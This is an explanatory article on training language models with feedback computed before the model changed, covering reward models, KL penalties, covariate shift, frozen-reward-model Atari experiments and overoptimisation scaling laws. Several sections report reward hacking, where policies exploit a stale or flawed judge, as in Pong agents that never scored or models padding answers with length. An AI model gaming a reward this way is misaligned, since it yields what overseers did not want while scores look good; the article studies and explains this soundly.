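# Training AI models on feedback computed before the model changed

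## What is computed in advance when a model is trained on feedback

Developers build a large language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. In post-training, developers change how the model answers, and much of this work relies on feedback. A person or another model judges some answers, and training makes answers like the better ones more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In many projects, developers compute the feedback before this training starts and keep using it as the model changes. The model may then give answers unlike any that were judged, and the old feedback may no longer hold for them.

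### One training run, in order

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the full training run that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3, a pretrained model, to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it produces the starting model for all the later steps. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible answer to each prompt.

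Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Most of the answers came from supervised models. A ranking of four answers contains six preference pairs (two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one), and a ranking of nine contains 36. The contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, so on more than a quarter of comparisons the label depended on who gave it.

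A pair records only which answer won. To get a numerical score for each answer, the developers fitted a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. The usual link between scores and pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If a prompt has only two possible answers, A with a score of 2 and B with a score of 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so a judge should pick A about 73 times in 100. A difference of 2 gives 0.88. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, so comparing pairs of answers can show only the differences between scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until it gives the recorded winners as high a probability as possible.

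Then the reinforcement learning began. The policy wrote new answers to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) made high-scoring answers more likely. This stage used no human labels at all. It did use a penalty for moving away from the starting model, in the form that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had used for summaries of Reddit posts:

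reward = score − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

Suppose the starting model gave A and B a probability of 50% each, training has moved the policy to 90% and 10%, and β is 0.1. For A the logarithm is 0.59, so its reward drops from 2 to 1.94. For B it is −1.61, so its reward rises from 1 to 1.16. Averaging the logarithm over the policy's own answers gives the KL divergence, which here is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

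Real training runs move the policy much further from the starting model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at 6 nats for one writing task and 10 for another. The policy's answers are, in geometric mean, about 400 times more likely under the policy than under the starting model at 6 nats, and about 22,000 times more likely at 10.

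Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on, because the reward model has a limited range. The penalty restrains the policy's movement but doesn't prevent it. Ziegler and colleagues show that the optimal policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. In the example, that policy gives A a probability of 99.995%. Choices of β also vary widely, from 0.1 in one of Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation runs to 0.0001 in Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi's *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), though the values are hard to compare because reward models score on different scales.

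The KL divergence describes the whole distribution of answers. The corresponding quantity for a single stored answer is its importance weight, which is the answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. A has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and B a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Applying these weights to an average over old answers gives an estimate for new ones. Suppose A and B are now two styles of answer, and the judge is wrong about 40% of A answers and 10% of B answers. Its error rate is 25% on the stored half-and-half mixture. Weighting the same stored answers gives 0.5 × 1.8 × 40% + 0.5 × 0.2 × 10% = 37%, which is the error rate on what the policy writes now. For a preference pair, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) multiplies the weights of the two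 answers. A pair of one A and one B gets 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, because the current policy produces such pairs about a third as often as the starting model did.

### Three dates and four designs

Each piece of feedback in such a run has three dates: when a model wrote the answer, when a judge evaluated it, and when the developers fitted the judge. "Judge" here covers a person, a reward model, or a language model with instructions. During InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, the policy kept writing new answers and the reward model scored them immediately, so the first two dates kept moving forward while the third stayed fixed. Wolf and colleagues see an important disadvantage in collecting preferences only once, because the reward model ends up scoring kinds of answers that were absent from its training data. Feedback is stale when it comes from an earlier policy's outputs and remains in use after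 the policy has changed. The term refers only to age, so stale feedback can still be accurate.

Two pairs of terms describe the first date. Answers are on-policy if the current policy wrote them and off-policy if they came from anywhere else. Training is online if it samples new answers as it goes and offline if it uses a fixed stored set. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, keep the two distinctions separate, but other writers often blur them. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls RLHF offline whenever the preference data are fixed, which would include a run with fresh answers and an old reward model. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) describes a middle case, "batched on-policy" training, in which the policy writes a large batch of answers and then takes many training steps on it. The answers are on-policy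 at the first step and become less so with each later step.

The dates separate four common designs.

| Design | Answers written | Answers judged | Judge fitted | What ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model with fresh answers | During training, by the current policy | During training, by the reward model | Before training, on earlier answers | The reward model |
| Fixed preference pairs | Before training, often by other models | Before training | Before training, if at all | The answers and their labels |
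| Data generated from written principles | Before training, by a model working from the principles | Before training, by a model that reads the principles | No fitting to these answers; the principles and the model reading them have dates of their own | The data, and the model that made them |
| Scored answers reused during reinforcement learning | During training, by the policy of some updates ago | Once, soon after writing | Before training, or never if a program checks the answers | The answers |

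InstructGPT belongs in the first row, and Olmo 3, a family of models with public training data, is a good example of the second. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), a language model judged half of Olmo 3's preference pairs. Nobody compared the answers in the other half. The developers treated a response from Qwen 3 32B, a capable model, as the better one and a response from a much smaller model as the worse. Olmo wrote neither response, so this half was off-policy before training began. The developers trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model.

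The third design starts from a text. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained a relatively harmless assistant from a short list of principles, with no human labels for harm. Anthropic now uses a successor to this approach. *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude uses the document to write conversations and responses and to rank responses, all of which can then train later versions of Claude.

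Reusing scored answers involves the shortest delays. Ziegler and colleagues had PPO take four training steps on each batch of 512 or 1,024 answers, so the fourth step learned from answers the policy had written three updates earlier. PPO allows for this by clipping the importance weights, which limits how far any one batch can push the policy. These runs also had a reward model, so the first and fourth designs can occur together. A feedback set is often fixed for only one round. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production pipelines are rarely a single pass, because developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models.

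### What computing in advance saves

Human judgment is slow and expensive. The training set of Stiennon and colleagues, about 65,000 comparisons in its public form, took thousands of hours of labellers' time. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), evaluators took just under a minute on average to make a simple choice between two answers. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), where the questions were deliberately hard and the answers long, such a choice took 419 seconds. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports paying between $0.10 and $0.70 per pair and collecting 2,000 to 3,000 judgments a week for about nine months. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues estimated the labour cost of a human-labelled example at about $1.30, based on an older crowdwork project.

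Reinforcement learning uses far more answers than people can affordably judge. One run by Ziegler and colleagues used two million answers, and having people compare them in pairs at $1.30 a pair would cost $1.3 million. Their largest run used 60,000 human labels, and the reward model supplied the rest of the feedback.

AI judges considerably weaken the argument that price justifies keeping the same labels throughout training. Banerjee and colleagues paid one to two cents per synthetic pair, which covered generating the conversation and both answers and querying the judge 32 times. At that rate, a million pairs would cost $10,000 to $20,000. A developer who uses an AI judge but never updates the labels during training needs a reason besides price.

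One reason to compute feedback in advance is that human labelling causes delays. Ziegler and colleagues instead had labellers judge the current policy's answers throughout training. The team refitted the reward model 19 times, and the run paused whenever the labels fell behind schedule. A bug in any part of the system stopped all of it, and a careless labeller's work could reach the reward model before anyone caught it. The team recommended collecting labels in large batches and freezing the reward model while the policy trains. Stiennon and colleagues worked in batches the following year. Written principles also shorten the wait, because a developer who changes the objective can generate new labels without hiring anyone. *Constitutional AI* states this motive explicitly.

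Stored feedback also makes experiments repeatable. Banerjee and colleagues trained three models, one of them from 2025, on the same human comparisons of Reddit summaries from 2020, so differences in the labels could not explain differences between the models. They used only models with downloadable weights for generating, judging and training, because the owner of a hosted model might update it during the study.

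People can read a stored dataset before a model learns from it. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a length bias found this way. In a fifth of the pairs that a GPT model had judged, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the other. In reinforcement learning, people cannot read fresh answers beforehand, because the model only generates them during training.

Inspecting the pairs easily reveals a difference in length, but it can miss a judge's tastes, which may pass to the policy through pairs that never mention the subject. *How Language Models Learn Taste* describes a search through 260,000 Olmo 3 pairs for a brand that models pick when asked to choose. The preferred answers named it three times and the rejected answers once. Yet preference training on the data of Tulu 3, another open model, moved that model's brand choices about 8 percentage points towards those of GPT-4o, which had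 rated the answers (90% interval: 2 to 14).

### Stale, mistaken and superseded feedback

Feedback can be wrong from the start, so bad results from old feedback are not always due to its age. The most heavily trained summarisation models of Ziegler and colleagues learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers nevertheless preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied text is easy to check. These were online runs, in which labellers judged the current policy's answers, so the labels were about as fresh as labels can be. The feedback already differed from what the developers wanted when the labellers gave it, and collecting more under the same instructions would have repeated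 the error.

Fitting the reward model can also introduce mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits to improve summaries. When an edit shortened the summary, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

Feedback is superseded when the standard for judging responses changes. In the InstructGPT project, contractors producing training data put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. For the final evaluation, the developers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". When the more helpful answer in a pair is also the harmful one, the two standards give opposite labels, even if the policy has not changed. Rewriting a constitution likewise supersedes the data generated from the old version.

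Feedback is stale in the strict sense when the judge was right about the answers it saw and the standard has not changed, but the policy now writes different answers. Showing the old answers to a trusted judge again helps distinguish this case from others. If the judge agrees with the old labels and the reward model fails only on the policy's current answers, drift is the likely cause, and the natural remedy is to collect new judgments on current answers. If the old labels were wrong even by the standard used at the time, the labelling instructions or the fitting need repair. If they are wrong only by today's standard, relabelling is needed and can start with the stored answers.

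In practice the cases overlap. The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored longer summaries higher from the start, and their policies learned to write longer summaries. When they controlled for length, the rate at which people preferred the policies' summaries to the reference summaries fell by about 5 percentage points. A judge's bias that matters little on the starting model's answers can matter more once training has pushed the policy in that direction.

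## Why an accurate judge becomes inaccurate as the model changes

A judge's accuracy always refers to particular answers. If a reward model agrees with people on 75% of test pairs, that figure holds for the models that wrote the test pairs, which are usually the models that wrote the training pairs too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the mismatch between this accuracy and the accuracy on the current policy's answers the reward-model generalisation gap. Ackermann and colleagues explain why it opens, in an argument with three premises:

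1. Given enough labels, developers end up with the reward model that best fits human preferences on the starting model's answers.
2. No reward model they could have fitted matches human preferences exactly.
3. Training changes which answers the policy writes.

So a different reward model would generally fit the new answers better than the one in use. More labels on the old answers don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of which model best fits the old answers. Statisticians call this covariate shift with a misspecified model. The inputs change, the correct label for each input stays the same, and the model cannot reproduce the labelling rule. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) recounts Shimodaira's analysis of the problem in 2000.

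### A judge that measures only length

Suppose an answer's true value is x − 0.1x², where x is its length in hundreds of words. The starting model writes answers of length 1, 2 and 3, with values of 0.9, 1.6 and 2.1. People compare these answers in pairs, and choose each one with the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for the two values. The judge is linear and scores an answer by multiplying its length by a slope. Fitting this judge to the pairs amounts to logistic regression on the differences in length, as Liu and colleagues explain for linear judges in general.

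With unlimited labels, the best slope is 0.6. The judge then predicts that people prefer length 2 to length 1 in 65% of cases, and length 3 to length 2 equally often. The true figures are 67% and 62%, so a developer who tested this judge would find only small errors.

The true difference in value between a longer answer b and a shorter answer a is (b − a) × (1 − 0.1(a + b)), so the longer answer is better only if the two lengths sum to less than 10. The judge always scores the longer answer higher. It therefore ranks every pair correctly between lengths 1 and 3, where the sum never exceeds 6, and every pair incorrectly when both answers are longer than 5. The true value peaks at 2.5 at length 5, then falls to 0 at length 10 and −2.4 at length 12, while the judge's scores for those lengths rise from 3 to 6 to 7.2. The judge predicts that 77% of people prefer length 12 to length 10, but only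 8% do.

A linear judge fitted on lengths 4 to 6 would have a slope of 0, and one fitted on lengths 9 to 11 would have a slope of −1. Adding more comparisons at lengths 1 to 3 would not produce either slope, however many were added.

How far the policy moves depends on β, the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting model. Suppose the starting model's answer lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by e^(score/β), which raises the average length by 0.15/β and leaves the spread unchanged.

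| β | Average length | KL divergence (nats) | Pairs the judge ranks correctly | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 0 | Almost all | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | Almost all | 2.25 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 18 | Half | 2.48 |
| 0.03 | 7 | 50 | Almost none | 2.08 |
| 0.015 | 12 | 200 | Almost none | −2.43 |

Training with the fixed judge improves the policy a lot at first. When the policy is at its best, the judge ranks pairs no better than chance. A fall in the judge's accuracy therefore means that further training in the same direction will do damage, not that training has already done so. Even at an average length of 7, the policy is better than the starting model.

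*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) reports a similar result in a real model. Sahoo and Shenk trained the open model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a score that counted citations, legal jargon and words. Average answers grew from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in its second half, close to the 256-token limit. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, where the limit could cut it off. The score was hand-built and had never fitted human judgments, so this was not a case of stale feedback. But the run does show how far training can lengthen a model's answers when the score keeps rewarding length that is no longer useful.

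### Testing the premises

The premise that the reward model is the best fit is nearly true when labels are plentiful. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, if the loss is bounded, the shortfall from the best fit shrinks towards zero as labels accumulate. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) notes that developers often collect comparisons from several models. The reward model then best fits that mixture, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

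The direction in which training moves the policy matters as much as the distance. The optimal policy weights answers exponentially by score, so training favours answers that the judge overrates. If two answers are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the judge overrates one by 0.3, then with β at 0.1 the optimal policy writes the overrated answer 20 times as often as the other. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) argues from this exponential weighting that average error on the starting model's answers is a poor measure of a reward model. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes a two-point example in which the reward looks predictive in the training data, but optimising it lowers the rate at which people accept the answers.

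The most debatable premise is that no available reward model matches human preferences, which Ackermann and colleagues assume. In their small demonstration, the policy picks points on a plane, the true reward is a wavy surface, and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units, far too few to copy the surface. The true reward rises at first, then falls as the policy leaves the region where the network is accurate. Large networks are much more flexible. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, argue that modern models are expressive enough to approximate the truth.

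A judge of any size would still fit some preferences imperfectly. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no single score per answer can reproduce all three preferences. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) assumes such cycles don't occur, as does most theory in this area.

Even if all three premises hold, we can infer little about harm from the judge's worsening fit. Suppose an answer's true value were the square root of its length. A linear judge cannot represent a square root, and its best slope would keep falling as answers grew longer, so the old fit would soon be out of date. Yet the judge would still rank every pair correctly at every length. Ackermann and colleagues give an upper bound on how much worse the old fit can be than a corrected one, but the actual loss may be small and has to be measured in experiments.

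### If the judge could represent preferences exactly

In the length example, developers could add a squared-length term to the judge. With unlimited labels at lengths 1 to 3, the judge would then learn the whole curve, including the decline after length 5, and would correctly rank answers of length 10 and 12 without having seen any that long. Ge and colleagues prove more generally that when the model class contains the true relationship, the ordinary fit to old data does as well on new data as any method could, up to a constant factor. Weighting the old examples to resemble the new ones is less efficient in that case. They also show that when the class does not contain the true relationship, the ordinary fit can stay wrong even with unlimited data.

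Even a judge of the right form becomes less accurate as the model drifts if it was trained on limited labels, because its small errors grow as the inputs move further from its training data. In the linear and logistic regressions that Ge and colleagues work through, the error on new inputs is roughly proportional to (d + s²)/n, where d is the number of parameters, s is how far the inputs have shifted and n is the number of labels. When the shift is already large, doubling it therefore means that about four times as many labels are needed to keep the error the same.

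In the length example, a small error in the labels can lead the policy to the wrong length. Suppose the labels put the value of length 2 at 1.55 instead of the true 1.6, and are otherwise exact. The curve through the three points is then 0.15 + 0.8x − 0.05x², which peaks at length 8. The true value at length 8 is 1.6, the same as at length 2, so a policy that moved from length 2 to the judge's optimum would gain nothing. An error of 0.05 is also easy to make, because estimating the difference in value between lengths 1 and 2 with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 1,800 comparisons of those two lengths.

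The guarantee also applies only above a minimum number of labels. For logistic regression with d parameters, the proof requires on the order of d⁴(1 + s⁶) labels, though Ge and colleagues acknowledge that fewer may be enough. Liu and colleagues report that the feature representation in LLaMA 7B, an open language model, has size 4,096. With that many parameters, d⁴ is about 280 trillion. The theorem explains why a flexible judge might stay accurate as the model changes, but it can't guarantee the accuracy of any judge that a developer is likely to have.

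A policy can also go wrong by choosing an answer that few of the judge's training comparisons covered. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, construct a problem with four possible answers and a judge that can represent the true reward exactly. A policy that always chooses the highest-scoring answer earns, on average, at least 0.1 less reward than the best policy, for any number of comparisons above one. The fitted judge is accurate about differences that the comparisons cover well, but it may give its highest score to an answer that they rarely cover.

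Zhu and colleagues fix this by scoring each policy pessimistically, at the lowest value consistent with the data. This lowers scores most for policies that favor rarely seen answers. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They think the penalty for moving away from the starting model serves the same purpose. Developers therefore have a reason to use the penalty even if they believe their reward model is flexible enough.

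### Low training error and high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show that a reward model can fit its training data closely and still produce a policy with high regret, meaning that the policy's true value is far below that of the best possible policy. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the result concerns a reward model with a known error bound, and the high regret arises under distribution shift.

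Suppose every ordinary answer has a true value of 0.5, and the judge scores all of them correctly. One odd answer is worth 0, but the judge gives it a score of 1. The starting model writes the odd answer once in 10,000 times, so the judge's mean squared error on the starting model's answers is 0.0001. This judge would pass almost any test. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy writes the odd answer 1.5% of the time. With β at 0.03, it writes it 99.9% of the time, and the average true value falls from about 0.5 to nearly 0. A policy that always writes the odd answer has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the starting model, which is within the range at which Ziegler and colleagues held their runs.

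Low training error does offer protection when the policy stays close to the judged answers. Tang and colleagues prove that the gap between a policy's average score and its average true value is at most

C × √(the judge's mean squared error on its training distribution)

where C is the square root of the average squared importance weight, taken over the old answers. For the policy in the previous section that moved from 50% and 50% to 90% and 10%, the weights are 1.8 and 0.2, and C is 1.28. The judge's error can therefore grow by little more than a quarter. For a policy that always writes the odd answer, C is 100. The judge's root-mean-square error is 0.01, so the bound is 1, which is exactly the amount by which the judge overrates that answer. If C is small for both the trained policy and the best policy, a low training error does imply low regret, provided that training has come close to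 maximising the score.

Developers can estimate C from the two models' probabilities, though rare answers with very large weights make the estimate unreliable. They usually cannot observe the judge's squared error, as Tang and colleagues point out, because preference labels don't show true values.

### Coverage, and why offline methods need more of it

Coverage describes how well the judged answers represent those that a policy might write. Song and colleagues measure it by the largest importance weight that any answer can have, and define two conditions:

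- **Global coverage:** the weight stays below some constant for every possible policy.
- **Local coverage:** the weight stays below some constant for every policy within a given KL divergence of the starting model.

Global coverage is very hard to meet. For every answer, there is a possible policy that always writes it, so the constant must be at least 1 divided by the starting model's probability of writing its least likely answer. A 50-token answer in which each token had a probability of one half would require a constant of at least about 10¹⁵. Local coverage is easier to meet but can still be weak. A policy only 1 nat from the starting model can give a weight of about 22,000 to an answer that it writes 10% of the time.

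Song and colleagues prove that local coverage is enough for online reinforcement learning with a fixed reward model, while direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on stored pairs, needs global coverage. The difference comes from how each method keeps the policy near the starting model. Online training samples from the current policy and penalises whatever has become more likely than it was at the start. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the optimal policy's KL divergence cannot exceed 2R/β, because beyond that the penalty would be larger than any possible gain in score. With scores between −1 and 1 and β at 0.1, the limit is 20 nats. This limit is loose, but it holds even for answers that nobody has judged.

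DPO has no such limit. It treats β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model) as an answer's score and adjusts the policy until these scores agree with the stored labels, but it checks the scores only on stored answers. Song and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, of which the starting model writes only two. Suppose the policy's implied scores for those two are each 0.1 too low. With β at 0.1, both probabilities are then e^(−1), or 37%, of what they should be. The missing 63% goes to the third answer, which appears in no stored pair. This error doesn't change the DPO loss, which depends only on the difference between the two scores. An online run would sample the third answer and receive a very large penalty for it.

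The proof shows that such a policy is compatible with accurate scores on the stored answers, but not that DPO usually produces one. Real networks share parameters across answers, so training on stored pairs also changes the probability of unseen answers, sometimes for the better. Song and colleagues give an example in which DPO can make the best answer more likely even though the stored pairs omit it, while both stored answers become less likely.

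Their experiments suggest that the missing restraint matters in practice. They trained two small models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, on stored comparisons of Reddit summaries. DPO moved the smaller model 45 nats from its starting point and the larger one 69. Adding a KL penalty on fresh samples cut these distances to 27 and 49 nats. It also improved the summaries. GPT-4 preferred the smaller model's summaries to the reference summaries 46% of the time, up from 42%, and the larger model's 51% of the time, up from 44%. The fresh samples had no labels, so part of the benefit of online training comes from observing what the model now writes, even if nobody judges it.

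## Training against a reward model that is never updated

The simplest way to compute feedback in advance is to fit a reward model once and train against it until the end. The oldest evidence about this design comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents (policies that choose actions instead of writing answers) to play Atari games and control simulated robots. They fit the reward model to a judge's comparisons between pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. They normally collected these comparisons throughout training, but in one variant they collected them all at the beginning.

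This variant performed poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, so rallies went on indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, because the agent met different situations as it learned. A beginner at Pong loses many points and wins few, so the early clips probably contained far more evidence about losing than about winning. They concluded that people generally need to give feedback during reinforcement learning, not only before it.

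This was an unusually hard test of old feedback because the agents began by acting at random. A language model can already write reasonable answers when its feedback training begins, so the early judgments cover much more of the behavior that matters.

### Nine games with frozen reward models

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested frozen reward models under more favorable conditions. Their agents first imitated an expert player, then trained for 50 million steps while a judge supplied up to 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and the rest along the way. In most runs the judge was a program that preferred whichever clip earned more points. For each of nine games, the team then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent against it from scratch. These reward models had learned from every stage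 of a successful run, including its most skilled play.

In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model kept learning. The scores they received from the reward model rose while their game scores collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues report no such collapse in the other six games (Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert and Seaquest). But freezing the reward model did not significantly improve results in any game, even though a fully trained reward model should make learning easier.

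The failures were in the three games the team had picked because they are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are rare, so many pairs of clips tie and fewer comparisons are informative. The reward models also tracked the game score less closely over short stretches of play than over long ones, and agents could exploit slightly mistimed rewards. For instance, if a reward model gives a reward just before the event that earns points, an agent could collect that reward repeatedly without ever completing the event.

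Agents also found loopholes when feedback continued. Game scores sometimes dropped while the reward model's scores rose, especially when the labels were noisy, but these drops were temporary. Once an exploit became common, it appeared in the clips, the judge marked it down, and the reward model learned to do the same. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking (a policy earning high scores through behaviour nobody wanted) only when the feedback was frozen. Including skilled play in the training data did not prevent this, probably because a new agent can take a different path through the game from the one that produced the labels.

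### Where the gold reward peaks

An Atari game has a true score that researchers can compare with the reward model's. Language tasks have no such score, and paying people to judge answers at every stage of training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated its score as the truth and called it the gold reward. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The team set aside 10% of the pairs for testing, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, and optimised policies against these smaller models, whose scores are called proxy rewards.

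They optimised with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. Best-of-n changes the output without training the policy. Its KL divergence from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats when n is 1,000.

With both methods the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. This later stage, where the proxy rises and the gold falls, is called overoptimisation. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let a and b be constants fitted to each set of runs. The gold reward then follows these formulas:

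Best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

Gold reward is measured in standard deviations of gold scores, with the starting model at 0. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted better than the alternatives they tried, but it cannot be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the same formula also fits policies trained directly on preference pairs, though a quadratic in d fits them about as well.

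The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b − b × log d, so the peak is at log d = a/b − 1, and the gold reward there is b × d. If, for example, a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 20 nats, and the gold reward is 1.79. The table compares this reward model with a slightly better one, with b = 0.35.

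| KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, b = 0.4 | Gold reward, b = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.52 | 1.61 |
| 20 | 1.79 (peak) | 2.13 |
| 41 | 1.65 | 2.24 (peak) |
| 100 | 0.79 | 1.94 |
| 150 | −0.03 | 1.51 |
| 300 | −2.44 | 0.03 |

Reducing b by an eighth doubles the KL divergence at which gold reward peaks and raises the best gold reward by a quarter. Relative to its peak, the curve has the same shape for all values of a and b. A run that stops at half the peak's KL divergence reaches 95% of the best gold reward, and one that stops at twice the peak's divergence ends with 92%. At about 7.4 times the peak's divergence, the policy is no better than the starting model. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies therefore loses little by stopping somewhat early.

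For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b). With a = 1 and b = 0.2, d is 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats and corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. Reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a limit in nats that works for one method doesn't transfer to the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

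### Larger reward models and more labels

With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, the constant a for reinforcement learning was nearly the same for every reward model, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Larger reward models therefore allowed more training before the decline.

More labels also helped, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons improved them substantially, but going through the same 2,000 four times made no difference. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on test pairs are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and the amount of training data.

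The team compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the reward model faster. The larger policy started out better and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was about the same.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied the effect of labels more closely. In their theoretical model, the gain in gold reward from M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats is at most

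σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the standard deviation of gold rewards and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, spending more KL divergence cannot raise this ceiling. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful budget by at most 0.7 nats. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37%.

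The model assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so judging one answer gives no information about the others. Because real reward models generalise between answers, the formula's limits in nats should not be applied to them directly. The slow growth does appear in experiments, though. Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, and fitted proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gold reward grew roughly with the square root of log M, even when added noise reversed a third of the labels.

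These experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of answers the starting model had already written, with no reinforcement learning. They therefore measure how well a reward model picks among familiar answers, whereas training can lead a policy to write very different ones. Even in this easier setting, each additional batch of old labels helped less than the one before.

### Noise, drift and the limits of a gold model

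A noisy reward model can overstate how much a policy has improved, even if the policy never gets worse. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Answers with a proxy reward 2 points above average then have a gold reward 1 point above average, on average. Selecting for a higher proxy reward therefore always raises the average gold reward, but only half as much as the proxy reward.

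The gold reward did fall in their experiments, so Gao and colleagues infer that something besides this kind of noise contributed. They think the main cause was the policy moving away from the answers the reward model had learned from, and they interpret b largely as a measure of that effect. This fits the account of drift in the previous section, but it remains an interpretation because they did not refit a reward model on later answers to see whether the decline went away.

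The gold model also has faults. When the policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, its best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole that lets water through its surface, and it scored higher, at 0.55. In the conference version of the paper, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) add that their method can give only a lower bound on overoptimisation, and that it probably underestimates more when the proxy is nearly as large as the gold model. The method also can't detect cases where the labels differ from what people intend.

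### What the KL penalty and ensembles can do

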